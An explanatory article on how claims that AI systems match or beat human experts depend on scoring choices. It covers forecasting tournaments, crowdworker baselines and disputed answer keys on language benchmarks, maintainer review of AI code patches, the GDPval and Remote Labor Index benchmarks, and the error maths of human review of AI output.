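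The bot team's score also varied by question type. In spring, the team scored −2.5 on yes-or-no questions, −5.0 on multiple-choice questions and +3.5 on numeric ones. These subsets are small, so the differences may be noise. If they are real, the bots could win a future round simply because it contains more numeric questions.

### The best AI, the typical AI and the best people

The summer teams had nearly equal scores, but professionals took the top four individual places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring. The best summer bot ranked fifth, above six of the ten professionals.

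The individual and team results may differ partly because bots gain more than professionals from pooling their forecasts. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Different developers build the bots, so some of the bots' errors cancel out. The professionals could see one another's forecasts and discuss each question, so each professional's forecast already drew on colleagues' views. Taking the median of ten such forecasts probably adds less.

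This also means that the individual ranking compares a person who can see the forecasts of nine expert colleagues with a bot that can't see other bots' answers, although many bots combine several forecasts of their own. If Metaculus recorded each professional's first forecast before revealing the others, it could measure how much of the professionals' lead in that ranking comes from working as a group. For now, the ranking suggests that the best professionals working together still outperform any single bot, and the team score suggests that a well-chosen group of bots can nearly match them.

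Adding more bots made the team worse. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, equivalent to giving 62% to outcomes that the professionals gave 70%. The team's forecast was the median of all the bots' forecasts, and most of those bots were weaker than the top ten.

That score describes the typical entrant, which differs somewhat from the typical AI system. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, the series also includes a leaderboard of major models, all run with the same prompt. In spring, Metaculus entered more than 60 such bots in the main tournament, some based on weaker models. The best, which used GPT-5.1, came 18th of 173. Asking a chatbot for a probability is more like using one of these simple bots than one of the specialised systems at the top.

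The Cup is less informative about the typical AI system, because a high rank is easy to get in an open tournament. In the spring Cup, a simple Metaculus bot based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd in a field of 1,130 people, in the top 3%. But only 54 forecasters answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot also ranked 33rd among those, in the bottom half. Most of the people it beat had skipped many of the questions and scored zero on them.

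The same problem affects claims about the summer winner. According to Eclibra's headline, Mantic beat 676 superforecasters, but the article describes them as 676 people, some of them professionals. A Cup win shows a system can keep up with the strongest regular entrants over one season. FutureEval's ten professionals are a better baseline for the best human forecasters, because Metaculus chose them for their earlier records, not their results on the questions being scored.

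## Language benchmarks whose answer keys are disputed

The answer keys of many language benchmarks record what some people thought a text meant, and the human score measures how often other people agreed. Unlike forecasting questions, these benchmarks have no eventual outcome against which researchers can check people and AI systems. A model may beat the human score by reading better than people do, or by learning how the people who made the key tend to answer.

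### Who the humans were

SQuAD (the Stanford Question Answering Dataset) asks questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and each answer is a phrase from the paragraph. In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) report paying crowdworkers (people who do small tasks online) $9 an hour to write the questions and highlight the answers. At least two more workers answered each test question, at a recommended pace of 24 seconds per question. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023), a critical review of human baselines, reports that the researchers got a human score by grading one worker's answer against the others, which served as the answer key.

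For a few months in 2018, the best systems on SQuAD beat humans on exact match but not on F1. Exact match gives credit only for the same words as the key, while F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the key is "gravity" and someone highlights "under gravity", exact match is 0 and F1 is 0.67. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) reports that some systems had passed the human exact-match score of 82.3% by June 2018. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) dates the first F1 score above the human 91.2% to September 2018.

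How researchers measured human performance mattered even more. *NewsQA* (2016) used a different method from the SQuAD team's and put human F1 on SQuAD at 80.7%, compared with the team's 90.5%. A strong 2018 system scored 85.8%, between the two, though NewsQA's stricter method might have lowered its score too.

A second version, SQuAD 2.0, added questions that the paragraph does not answer. This time the human answer to each question was chosen by majority vote among an average of 4.8 workers, who earned $10.50 an hour and had about a minute per question. The researchers acknowledged that using a single person's answers in the first version had probably underestimated human performance. Systems still passed the new human F1 score of 89.5% within a year.

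*SuperGLUE* (2019) put eight language tasks and two diagnostic sets on one leaderboard, with human scores from several studies. The table shows five of these ten tests, with the best result among the five leading systems that Tedeschi and colleagues listed in 2023.

| Task | Who answered | Hourly pay | Questions people answered | Human | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Majority of five crowdworkers | $23.75 | 100 of 3,245 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
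| MultiRC | Majority of four native speakers | Not stated | All 166 | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| RTE | Majority of five crowdworkers | $17 | 500 of 3,000 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| ReCoRD | 2,257 crowdworkers | $3.60 | All 10,000 | 91.7 | 96.4 |
| WiC | Average of individual scores | Not stated | 300 of 1,400 | 80.0 | 77.7 |

Systems beat people on six of the ten sets. Tedeschi and colleagues say the most glaring problem is that people and systems were scored on different test sets. Testing people on a random sample favours neither side, but it makes the human score imprecise. With 100 BoolQ questions, the 95% confidence interval for the human score runs from about 81% to 94%, which includes the best system's score. Low pay may also have lowered the human score on ReCoRD, but the tasks differ in too many ways to tell.

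### Mistakes that a model can learn

Some of the answers in the keys are wrong. In one BoolQ passage, shower gel is described as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the answer in the key is that it is bad to wash your hair with it. In MultiRC, "Mass of the object" is marked correct and "The object's mass" is marked incorrect for the same question. Tedeschi and colleagues looked for such cases in tasks with suspiciously low human scores, so their examples don't show how common the errors are.

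Errors of this kind can lower people's scores more than models', because a model trained on similar examples can learn the patterns in the answer key. In one SuperGLUE task, the key usually marks a statement as following from a text if the text contains it word for word, and as false if the text puts "I don't think" before it. But someone who says "I don't think the system is going to get fixed" has not established that it won't be, so a careful reader may be marked wrong on a question where a model gets credit for matching the pattern.

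At a conference in Copenhagen, 25 people judged six WiC items, which ask whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The majority disagreed with the answer key on three of the six, and individual answers matched it 52% of the time. However, the researchers had not chosen typical items, and the three disputed items are among their examples of problematic ones.

Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, tried removing disputed items from GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor. On a task about whether two sentences mean the same thing, Google's BERT model beat the majority vote of five crowdworkers by 85.4% to 80.8%. On the items where all five workers agreed, people won by 90.2% to 88.9%. That selection favours people because it keeps the items these same workers found clear. BERT's lead on the full task also depended on how many training examples it had. The workers had seen 20 examples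 and BERT about 3,700, and a version of BERT trained on 1,000 scored 78.5%, below the human score.

Tedeschi and colleagues conclude that claims of superhuman language understanding lacked support, and that the evidence did not show people to be better either. The leaderboards are now outdated, but researchers still produce human scores in these ways.

### When experts split 70 to 30

A model can also look superhuman when the key contains no careless mistakes. Suppose that experts split 70 to 30 on every question of a yes-or-no test, and that the key to each question is one randomly chosen expert's answer. A second expert agrees with the key if both hold the majority view or both hold the minority view, which happens with probability

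$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58.$$

A model that always gives the majority answer agrees with the key 70% of the time, 12 points more than the second expert, although it has no information that the experts lack. If a share $p$ of experts hold the majority view, the model's lead is $(1-p)(2p-1)$. The lead peaks at 12.5 points when experts split 75 to 25 and is zero when they all agree or split evenly.

Part of the lead comes from comparing the model with one person. The majority vote of five experts would match the key 63% of the time. Changing the key also changes the scores:

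| What the answers are marked against | One random expert | Model |
|---|---|---|
| One other expert's answer | 58% | 70% |
| The majority answer | 70% | 100% |
| The truth, if the majority is always right | 70% | 100% |
| The truth, if the majority is always wrong | 30% | 0% |

The model can predict which answer is more common among experts. This doesn't establish that it is right more often than they are, because the first two rows would be the same whether the majority is right or wrong. If the majority is right on a share $r$ of the questions, the model is right on $r$ of them and a random expert on $0.3 + 0.4r$, so the model is better only if $r$ is above one half.

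In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), Nakamura, Tan and Yean classified texts from 14 political science studies and had 13 language models do the same. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the seven tasks where the three researchers agreed more, they scored 0.61 with one another, and all but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the other seven tasks, the researchers scored only 0.28 with one another, while the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44 with them. The models exceeded the human level of agreement mainly on the tasks where people disagreed more, as one would expect if models tend to give the more common answer.

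Better instructions can remove much of the disagreement. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the coding rules for one task, agreement among the humans rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Several models then reached 0.54 to 0.64, so the best matched the humans.

### Expected accuracy and expected F1

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, calculate what score an expert should get when the key is a majority vote. Let $p$ be the chance that an expert gives the majority answer, and $m$ the share of cases that the majority calls positive. Then

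$$\text{expected accuracy} = p, \qquad \text{expected F1} = \frac{2mp}{2mp + 1 - p}.$$

If experts agree with the majority 90% of the time, their expected F1 is 0.90 when 50% of cases are positive but only 0.15 when 1% are. A low human F1 may therefore reflect rare positives rather than poor judgement.

Disagreement among experts also makes skill harder to detect. Random guessing on yes-or-no questions scores about 50% however much the experts disagree. An expert beats that by 40 points when $p$ is 0.9 but by only 10 when it is 0.6, so a small test might not distinguish an expert from someone guessing.

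The researchers tested this on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists set the key by majority vote, and three others provided the human baseline. These are the results for spotting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with Google's Gemini 3 as the model:

| Agreement among the five | Images | Human F1 | Gemini 3 F1 | Human accuracy | Gemini 3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three to two | 50 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 67% | 62% |
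| Four to one | 105 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 90% | 77% |
| Unanimous | 345 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 98% | 72% |

On the 50 most disputed images, the model scored higher than the radiologists on F1 but lower on accuracy. It flagged about 48 of them, and flagging all 50 would have given an F1 of 0.73, so its higher F1 is weak evidence of skill. On images where the panel agreed, the radiologists scored far higher on both metrics.

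For an enlarged heart, the radiologists scored an F1 of 0.68 overall and Gemini 3 scored 0.66, but on the 162 unanimous images the scores were 0.70 and 0.35. This is the paper's clearest case of a gap hidden by the overall score, though only about six of those images were positive. Gemini 3's low F1 came mostly from about 13 false alarms, and its accuracy was 91% against the radiologists' 98%.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of expert agreement, especially when the overall score is below 80%. The advice is good, but the 80% threshold is poorly supported. They justify it by saying that someone guessing by coin toss has a 2% chance of reaching 80% on 30 questions. The correct figure is 0.07%, and 2% is the chance of reaching 70%. Also, when positives are rare, a system that labels every case negative can score well above 80% on accuracy.

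When experts agree only 60% of the time, a typical expert should expect to score about 60%, but a model could score higher. A model that had learned to predict the majority answer would score 100% against an answer key based on majority answers, so it goes too far to say that people and machines alike should expect about 60%.

Unanimous items also favour people somewhat, because a sixth radiologist will usually agree with five others even if they share a mistake. The paper's results for MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, favour people more strongly. A Claude Sonnet model matched the key on 61% of pairs where three of five people had agreed, 78% where four had, and 89% where all five had. The simulated human scored 60%, 80% and 100%, but the 100% was guaranteed because the researchers drew its answers from the five that made up the key. A new person would sometimes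 disagree, as happened with the X-rays, where the three separate radiologists averaged 95% on unanimous findings.

### Scoring a model by its agreement with experts

Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, drop the single key. They gave 360 conversations between a doctor and a patient, all acted or partly written by a language model, to seven resident physicians and several models. Each listed three possible diagnoses. For any two lists, let $R$ be the share of cases in which they have at least one diagnosis in common. With $A$ for the model and $E$ for an expert, the model's relative recall is

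$$\frac{(1-H)\,\max R_{AE} + H\,\overline{R_{AE}}}{(1-H)\,\min R_{EE'} + H\,\overline{R_{EE'}}},$$

where a bar means an average and $H$, from 0 to 1, sets how demanding the test is. At $H = 1$ the formula divides the model's average agreement with the experts by the experts' average agreement with one another. A score above 1 means that the model agrees with the doctors more than they agree among themselves. Relative precision works the same way but counts the share of matching pairs of diagnoses.

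| Model | Relative precision, first diagnosis | Relative recall, three diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| GPT-4o | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.88 | 1.11 |
| Llama-405B | 0.88 | 0.92 |

DeepSeek-R1 agrees with the doctors less than they agree with each other when only the first diagnosis counts, but more when the first three count. At $H = 0$ the test becomes very easy, because it compares the model's highest agreement with any one doctor to the lowest agreement between two doctors. If pairs of doctors agree on 40% to 70% of cases, a model passes by agreeing with just one doctor on 41%.

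Kopanichuk and colleagues take scores above 1 as a sign that models can be more consistent than human experts. In the 70 to 30 example, a model that always gave the majority answer would score 0.70/0.58, or 1.21, higher than any model in the table. A score above 1 therefore means that a model gives typical answers. A doctor who was right when colleagues were wrong would score below 1.

These data could support a better test. In half of the conversations, an expert played a patient with a disease chosen in advance. Scoring the doctors and the models against that disease would show which group was right more often.

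### When the majority knows better

The main objection is that the majority answer may be better than any one expert's, which would make a model that predicts it more useful than a single expert. The majority answer is better when a correct answer exists and the experts make their mistakes independently. If each of five experts is right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) offers some support from a study of hate speech on TikTok. An expert who had not seen the crowdworkers' labels agreed with their majority on 88.3% of 120 items, and on 96.3% of the items where the workers were unanimous. The expert also agreed with individual workers more than the workers agreed with each other. The same pattern gives a model a relative score above 1, so it cannot establish expertise by itself. It is persuasive here because there were other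 reasons to trust the expert.

Having experts vote on the answer key does not correct a mistake they share. In the o1 study, the typical clinician and the model both greatly overestimated the chance of a urinary tract infection after a positive test. The model's estimate would have scored as nearly right against a key built from the clinicians' answers.

A majority vote also doesn't reveal the truth when people disagree about where to draw a line. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts on the boundary between hateful and offensive. In 73.1% of the pairs of annotators who chose different labels, both had highlighted largely the same words as evidence. For such items, researchers could ask for a forecast of the share of experts who would say yes, then grade it with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, where lower is better. If experts split 70 to 30 and one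 expert's answer is used as the outcome, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while a model that is certain of the majority answer gets 0.30.

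## AI agents against professionals: tests passed, blind preference and accepted work

Finished work, such as a program, a sales report or an advertisement, has no answer key like the ones language benchmarks use, even if people dispute those, so researchers must decide what counts as success. They can run automated tests, ask experts which of two versions they prefer, or ask whether a client would accept the result. AI agents, language models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, have scored very differently depending on the measure.

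### Code that passes its tests

METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, compared two of these methods on the same code. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Human developers had already finished each task and written tests for it, which the agent could not see. The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its attempts, give or take 19 percentage points.

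METR's researchers then read 15 of the agent's solutions and judged that the projects could use none of them unchanged. Only four had passed the developers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. But four solutions are too few to show that test-passing work is rarely usable. Even if 40% of it were, a sample of four would contain no usable solutions about one time in eight.

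The agent does better on a third metric, time saved. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to fix each solution, while the original developers had needed 78 minutes to do each task from scratch. That would save nearly half the time, although the agent finished none of the tasks. METR calls these estimates very rough, and they may leave out the time a developer spends reading unfamiliar code. In an earlier METR trial, AI tools slowed experienced developers down.

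### How much human code would maintainers merge?

A larger study by METR (2026) put human solutions through the same review, which the 2025 study had not done. Four open-source maintainers, who decide which changes enter their projects, reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) from five AI models. The patches addressed 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 software problems. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged, or accepted. METR did not tell them who had written each patch.

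The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human patches. METR divides each model's merge rate by that figure, and reports that merge rates were on average 34.9 points below test scores before this adjustment and 24.2 points below afterwards. Those two gaps imply the AI averages in this table:

| | Passed the tests | Would be merged | Merge rate among patches that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
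| Human patches | 100% | 68% | 68% |
| AI patches | about 58% | about 23% | about 40% |

The maintainers rejected 60% of the test-passing AI code, but they also rejected 32% of the human code. More than half of the AI rejection rate therefore reflects strict or inconsistent reviewing, and the other 28 points are a real difference between the AI and human patches.

Humans lead by a similar margin on both metrics, 42 percentage points by tests and 45 by merges, but the ratio of the human rate to the AI rate grows from 1.7 to 3. The human score of 100% on the tests is weak evidence of skill, because SWE-bench is built around the human patches.

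METR's adjustment is correct if maintainers sometimes reject good patches at random but never merge bad ones. If they also merge some bad ones, the adjusted AI rate is too high. But the comparison also has a bias against the agents, which had one attempt and no feedback, while the human patches were final versions that developers usually revise after feedback. Human first drafts would probably have scored below 68%. For this reason, METR does not treat its result as a limit on what agents can do.

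Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that developers write them to check one change, so they may reject other valid solutions. METR counted every patch that failed the tests as unmergeable, then had maintainers review a few of them. The maintainers found valid patches for one problem out of 27. Even if the true rate were 19%, about the highest consistent with this small sample, correcting for it would add only eight percentage points to the AI merge rate.

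### Two benchmarks of professional work

Outside programming, the two best-known comparisons of AI with professionals give very different impressions. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, asked experts to choose between unlabeled AI and human work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, bought old projects from freelancers and gave AI agents the same briefs. Evaluators then judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version.

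Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compare the two benchmarks in detail. This table combines their comparison with figures from the original papers:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Experts wrote them, drawing on their own jobs | Mostly real freelance projects |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | Designs, videos, audio and 3D models |
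| Tasks in the main comparison | 220 | 240 |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Materials | Full instructions and any files needed | The client's brief and any files needed |
| Graders | Experts in the occupation, who see unlabelled versions | Three evaluators, who know which version is human |
| Average time per judgement | 109 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Ties | Reported separately from wins | Counted as successes |

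Both benchmarks leave out much of real work. GDPval covers only occupations in which most tasks are digital. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require talking to the client. It also excludes back-end programming, because evaluators could not easily inspect it in a web browser. Leaving out back-end programming probably lowers AI scores, since programming is one of the things agents do best. Both benchmarks also provide unusually complete instructions. When OpenAI cut GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse.

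GDPval's blinding was imperfect because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name and OpenAI's models used many em dashes. The Remote Labor Index did not use blinding, so prejudice against AI work could have lowered the AI agents' scores.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, which is weak evidence that they could recognise acceptable work. Two people who each passed a random 3% of deliverables would agree 94% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. The researchers also audited every deliverable that evaluators had passed, which is a better safeguard against wrongly passing work. GDPval's experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, but the deliverables they compared were much closer in quality.

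### What a tie is worth

Adding ties to wins changes the score at which AI and humans are equal. If graders call a share $t$ of comparisons a tie, two equally good professionals would each win or tie

$$\frac{1+t}{2}$$

of the time. With no ties, that is 50%. With 14% ties, it is 57%.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro has the best GDPval score that Brand and Burnham list as of February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. With that many ties, parity is a combined 57% wins and ties rather than 50%, so the model's total of 74% is 17 points above parity. Another version of the model had 50% wins and 21% ties. It trails GPT-5.2 Pro by three points if ties count as wins, but by ten if only wins count.

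The same formula can estimate the human level on the Remote Labor Index, where nobody tested a second freelancer. One exactly as good as the first would score between 50% and 100%, depending on how often evaluators judged their work equally good. An AI score of 15.8% is therefore about a sixth to a third of the human level. The human level could be even lower if freelancers sold the researchers their better work, since an average freelancer would match it less often.

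### How much of the gap remains

| | 2025 papers | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, wins and ties | 47.6% | 74% | |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% | 4% | 15.8% |

In the 2025 GDPval paper, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1. Patwardhan and colleagues write that models matched or beat experts in "just over half the tasks", which contradicts their figure of 47.6%. By February 2026, AI had overtaken humans on GDPval, with a score of 74%. That result predates Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so current models can probably do better.

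On the Remote Labor Index, professionals remain far ahead of AI agents. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5, the best agent, succeeds on 15.8% of projects, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best agent's success rate was originally 2.5%.

The Decoder reports a score of 16.1% for Fable 5. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, that figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls interrupted the test. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22 projects, it would have scored 14.6%, still well ahead of the other models.

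GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval but an automation rate of 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. This difference comes mostly from the tasks. The two sets of graders answered fairly similar questions, since on both benchmarks the AI's version had to be about as good as the professional's.

In a follow-up reported in the GDPval paper, OpenAI gave other experts a sample of the deliverables with which GPT-5 had lost to a professional. The experts rated about 29% of them as bad or catastrophic and the rest as at least acceptable. In 23% of cases, they preferred GPT-5's version. If that sample was typical, and if the work that won was usable too, roughly 80% of GPT-5's deliverables were good enough to use. Asking about usability instead of preference would therefore double GPT-5's score on the same GDPval tasks, so measuring acceptance does not by itself explain a score near zero on the Remote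 Labor Index.

Brand and Burnham attribute the low scores on the Remote Labor Index partly to longer projects and partly to models' general weakness with images, video and sound. The newer results support the second explanation. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates on the index did not fall for projects that take humans longer, although they did on GDPval. Agents can produce some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they cannot reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

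About 18% of the 2025 agents' deliverables on the index included corrupted files, and 36% were incomplete, such as an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. The agents' few successes were mainly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and data visualisation.

No study has fully separated the effects of the tasks from those of the graders. Researchers could do so by having the Remote Labor Index's evaluators grade a sample of GDPval deliverables and GDPval's experts grade some of the Index's freelance projects.

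### Time and money as part of the metric

Comparisons of work also depend on how much time or money each side may spend. METR's RE-Bench (2024) gave AI agents and human experts the same machine-learning research problems. The agents led when both sides had two hours, but the humans led when both had longer, because they gained more from the extra time.

A hypothetical example shows how the choice of budget can decide the winner. The agent costs $25 an hour and the human $100.

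| Budget for each side | Agent's score | Human's score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 40 | 10 |
| 8 hours | 50 | 55 |
| $800 (32 agent hours or 8 human hours) | 60 | 55 |

The human wins when each side has eight hours, but the agent wins when the two are compared at equal cost, even though the human's work is the same in both comparisons. Equal time is the right comparison when there is a deadline, and equal cost when there is a fixed budget. As with diagnostic tests, a score that ignores spending favours whichever side spends more.

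RE-Bench's result is for agents from 2024. Humans probably now need a longer time budget to overtake agents, or no longer overtake them at all. METR later included RE-Bench's tasks in the set it uses to estimate time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half of the time. This measure does not give humans and agents the same number of hours, so it cannot show whether humans still do better at longer budgets.

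Agents have also become better at using large budgets. For the 2026 tests on the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety added a second agent that criticises the first one's work and sends it back for revision. The researchers report that, with this addition, spending more produced better deliverables.

The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is partly due to more time and better software. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little suitable software. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and the critic. More time and better software alone do not explain the rise, because Claude Opus 4.5 already had some of these improvements and scored only about 4%. Better models, the critic or both must account for most of it.

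The 2026 models did not have equal budgets either, since Fable 5 could spend $150 per project and the other two could spend $50. If every run had used its full budget, each accepted project would have cost about $950 with Fable 5, $800 with GPT-5.5 and $600 with Opus 4.8. Opus would then be the cheapest of the three per accepted project, and slightly cheaper than the freelancers, who charged an average of $633. But these figures are upper limits, because the researchers set the budgets so that most runs would finish below them. Data on actual spending per project would show whether Fable 5 still leads at equal cost.

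Human review is another expense that a win rate leaves out. On GDPval, a professional needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task, and an expert needed 109 minutes to assess an AI's version. Suppose the professional checks the AI's work once and redoes the task if the result is not good enough. Ignoring the few minutes that the model needs, the expected time is

$$109 + (1-w)\times 404 \text{ minutes},$$

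where $w$ is the share of AI deliverables that are good enough. The AI saves time only if $w$ is above 27%.

GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as a professional when Patwardhan and colleagues counted only the time to produce the work, but 1.12 times as fast when they included the time to review and redo it. GPT-4o, an older model, made the process slower than working without AI. A success rate of 74% would make the process nearly twice as fast.

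This calculation understates the benefit of using AI in one respect, because a professional could often repair a weak draft instead of starting again. But it also assumes that the reviewer catches every bad deliverable, which overstates the benefit. Experts rated about 3% of the GPT-5 losses they re-examined as catastrophic, and one such mistake could outweigh many hours of saved work.

### Do cheap scores at least rank systems correctly?

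People who rely on automated scores can concede that the scores are too high but argue that they still rank systems correctly. If they do, that would be a good reason to keep using them, because human grading is slow and expensive.

The Center for AI Safety's results partly support that view. Its researchers built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its average score for four older models matched the human graders' 3.3%. They then tried it on two newer models:

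| | Human graders | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge put both models far above the older ones and in the right order, but its scores were 2.3 to 2.9 times too high. The rank correlation between its scores and the human ones was 0.90, where 1 means the same order throughout. The scores were inflated partly because the judge could not operate design software well enough to find hidden faults. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, while its 3D model was crude and untextured.

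METR's study of merged code gives a less reassuring result. These are its estimates of each model's time horizon:

| | Scored by tests | Scored by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

The best model stays in first place, but GPT-5 falls from second to joint last. The rank correlation is only 0.46. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, and the order in the middle could easily be noise. But GPT-5 plausibly fell because maintainers found its code quality substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models, and automated tests do not measure code quality.

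GDPval's automated grader, which is based on GPT-5, has a different bias. It agreed less with the human experts when it judged OpenAI's stronger models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect to earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. Such a bias could change the ranking of competing companies' models. Overall, the grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than the experts agreed with one another. But most of the models usually lost to the professionals. Judging by the five models whose results the paper states, always choosing the professional's version would have agreed with the experts in roughly two out of three comparisons.

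Rankings can also depend on which human judgement a proxy score is meant to approximate. In the first Remote Labor Index results, Grok 4 tied for second by number of projects completed but came fourth by their dollar value. ChatGPT agent was fifth on both measures and third when evaluators compared AI deliverables with each other. These differences mean little, because the systems completed so few projects that most neighbours in the ranking were only one project apart. The leader, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the available money, because it succeeded mostly on cheaper projects.

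Automated scores are therefore reasonable for spotting large differences between AI systems, but a correct ranking doesn't show whether any of the systems has caught up with people, because that depends on their absolute scores. If an AI judge inflates scores as much as this one did, a model that matches professionals on 20% of projects would seem to match them on 46% to 58%, and some readers would conclude that it had reached parity.

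People could correct much of this error without grading everything. The AI judge passed about 45 of Opus 4.8's 240 deliverables. If people checked only those 45, they would remove the false successes with less than a fifth of the usual work, but they would miss any good deliverables that the judge had rejected. Checking a small random sample of the rejected ones would show how often that happens.

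## Human reviewers and the AI systems they check

A person's own accuracy is a poor guide to how useful their check of an AI system's work will be. Suppose an AI system and a doctor judge the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases and each get 100 wrong, so both are 90% accurate. If they get the same 100 wrong, the doctor will agree with all of the system's mistakes. If they get different cases wrong, the doctor will disagree with all of the system's mistakes, but also with 100 of its correct answers.

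Two other rates describe a reviewer better. The catch rate, $h$, is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer corrects. The wrongful override rate, $f$, is the share of the AI's correct answers that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones.

### The error rate after review

If the AI's error rate is $e$, a final answer can be wrong because the AI erred and the reviewer missed it, or because the AI was right and the reviewer overruled it. The team's error rate is therefore

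$$e(1-h) + (1-e)f.$$

If an AI is wrong 5% of the time, and a reviewer catches 60% of its errors but wrongly overrules 5% of its correct answers, review raises the error rate to 6.75%. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer fixes 30 of the 50 errors but makes about 48 of the 950 correct answers wrong.

Review lowers the error rate only if $h/f$ is greater than $(1-e)/e$. The better the AI, the harder that is, as the same reviewer's results with four different systems show:

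| AI error rate | Error rate after review | Highest $f$ at which review still reduces errors |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15.5% | 25.7% |
| 10% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 6.75% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 5.35% | 0.6% |

Weighting errors by the harm they cause, instead of just counting them, can change whether human review is better than relying on the AI alone. At an AI error rate of 5%, review prevents AI errors in 3% of cases and adds wrongful overrides in 4.75%. Review still lowers the expected harm if an uncorrected AI error is more than about 1.6 times (4.75/3) as harmful as a wrongful override, not counting the reviewer's time.

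That calculation suits tasks in which the AI and the reviewer make different kinds of mistakes, such as when an AI approves payments and a reviewer can only block them. In diagnosis, AI errors and wrongful overrides both include missed diseases and false alarms, which therefore have to be counted separately.

### Eight radiologists and a prostate cancer model

*Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to calculate both rates. Eight radiologists looked for clinically significant prostate cancer on MRI scans, and their answers were checked against biopsy results. In the first study, they diagnosed 75 patients unaided, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. At least a month later, they saw how they and the AI had scored. They then judged 100 patients, half of them new, with the AI's answer visible from the start.

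| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| AI error rate | 30.7% | 24.0% |
| AI errors corrected ($h$) | 64 of 184 (35%) | 61 of 192 (32%) |
| Correct AI answers overruled ($f$) | 83 of 416 (20%) | 112 of 608 (18%) |
| Error rate after review | 33.8% | 30.4% |

The radiologists' error rate without the AI was 36.8% in the first study, so the AI helped them, but it would have done better alone. When they initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer only a fifth of the time. When they kept their own answer, they were right in 44% of cases. Showing them their own scores and the AI's did not significantly improve their results.

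Chen and colleagues report accuracy, AUC, sensitivity and specificity, and the AI led on all four. They suggest that the radiologists' results are "somewhat justified" because doctors are wary of missing cancer, but the radiologists' overrides added more missed cancers than they corrected, and more false alarms than they removed. In the first study, the overrides corrected 16 missed cancers but introduced 20, and removed 48 false alarms but introduced 63. In the second, they corrected 15 missed cancers but introduced 26, and removed 46 false alarms but introduced 86. No weighting of missed cancers against false alarms would put the average radiologist ahead of the AI.

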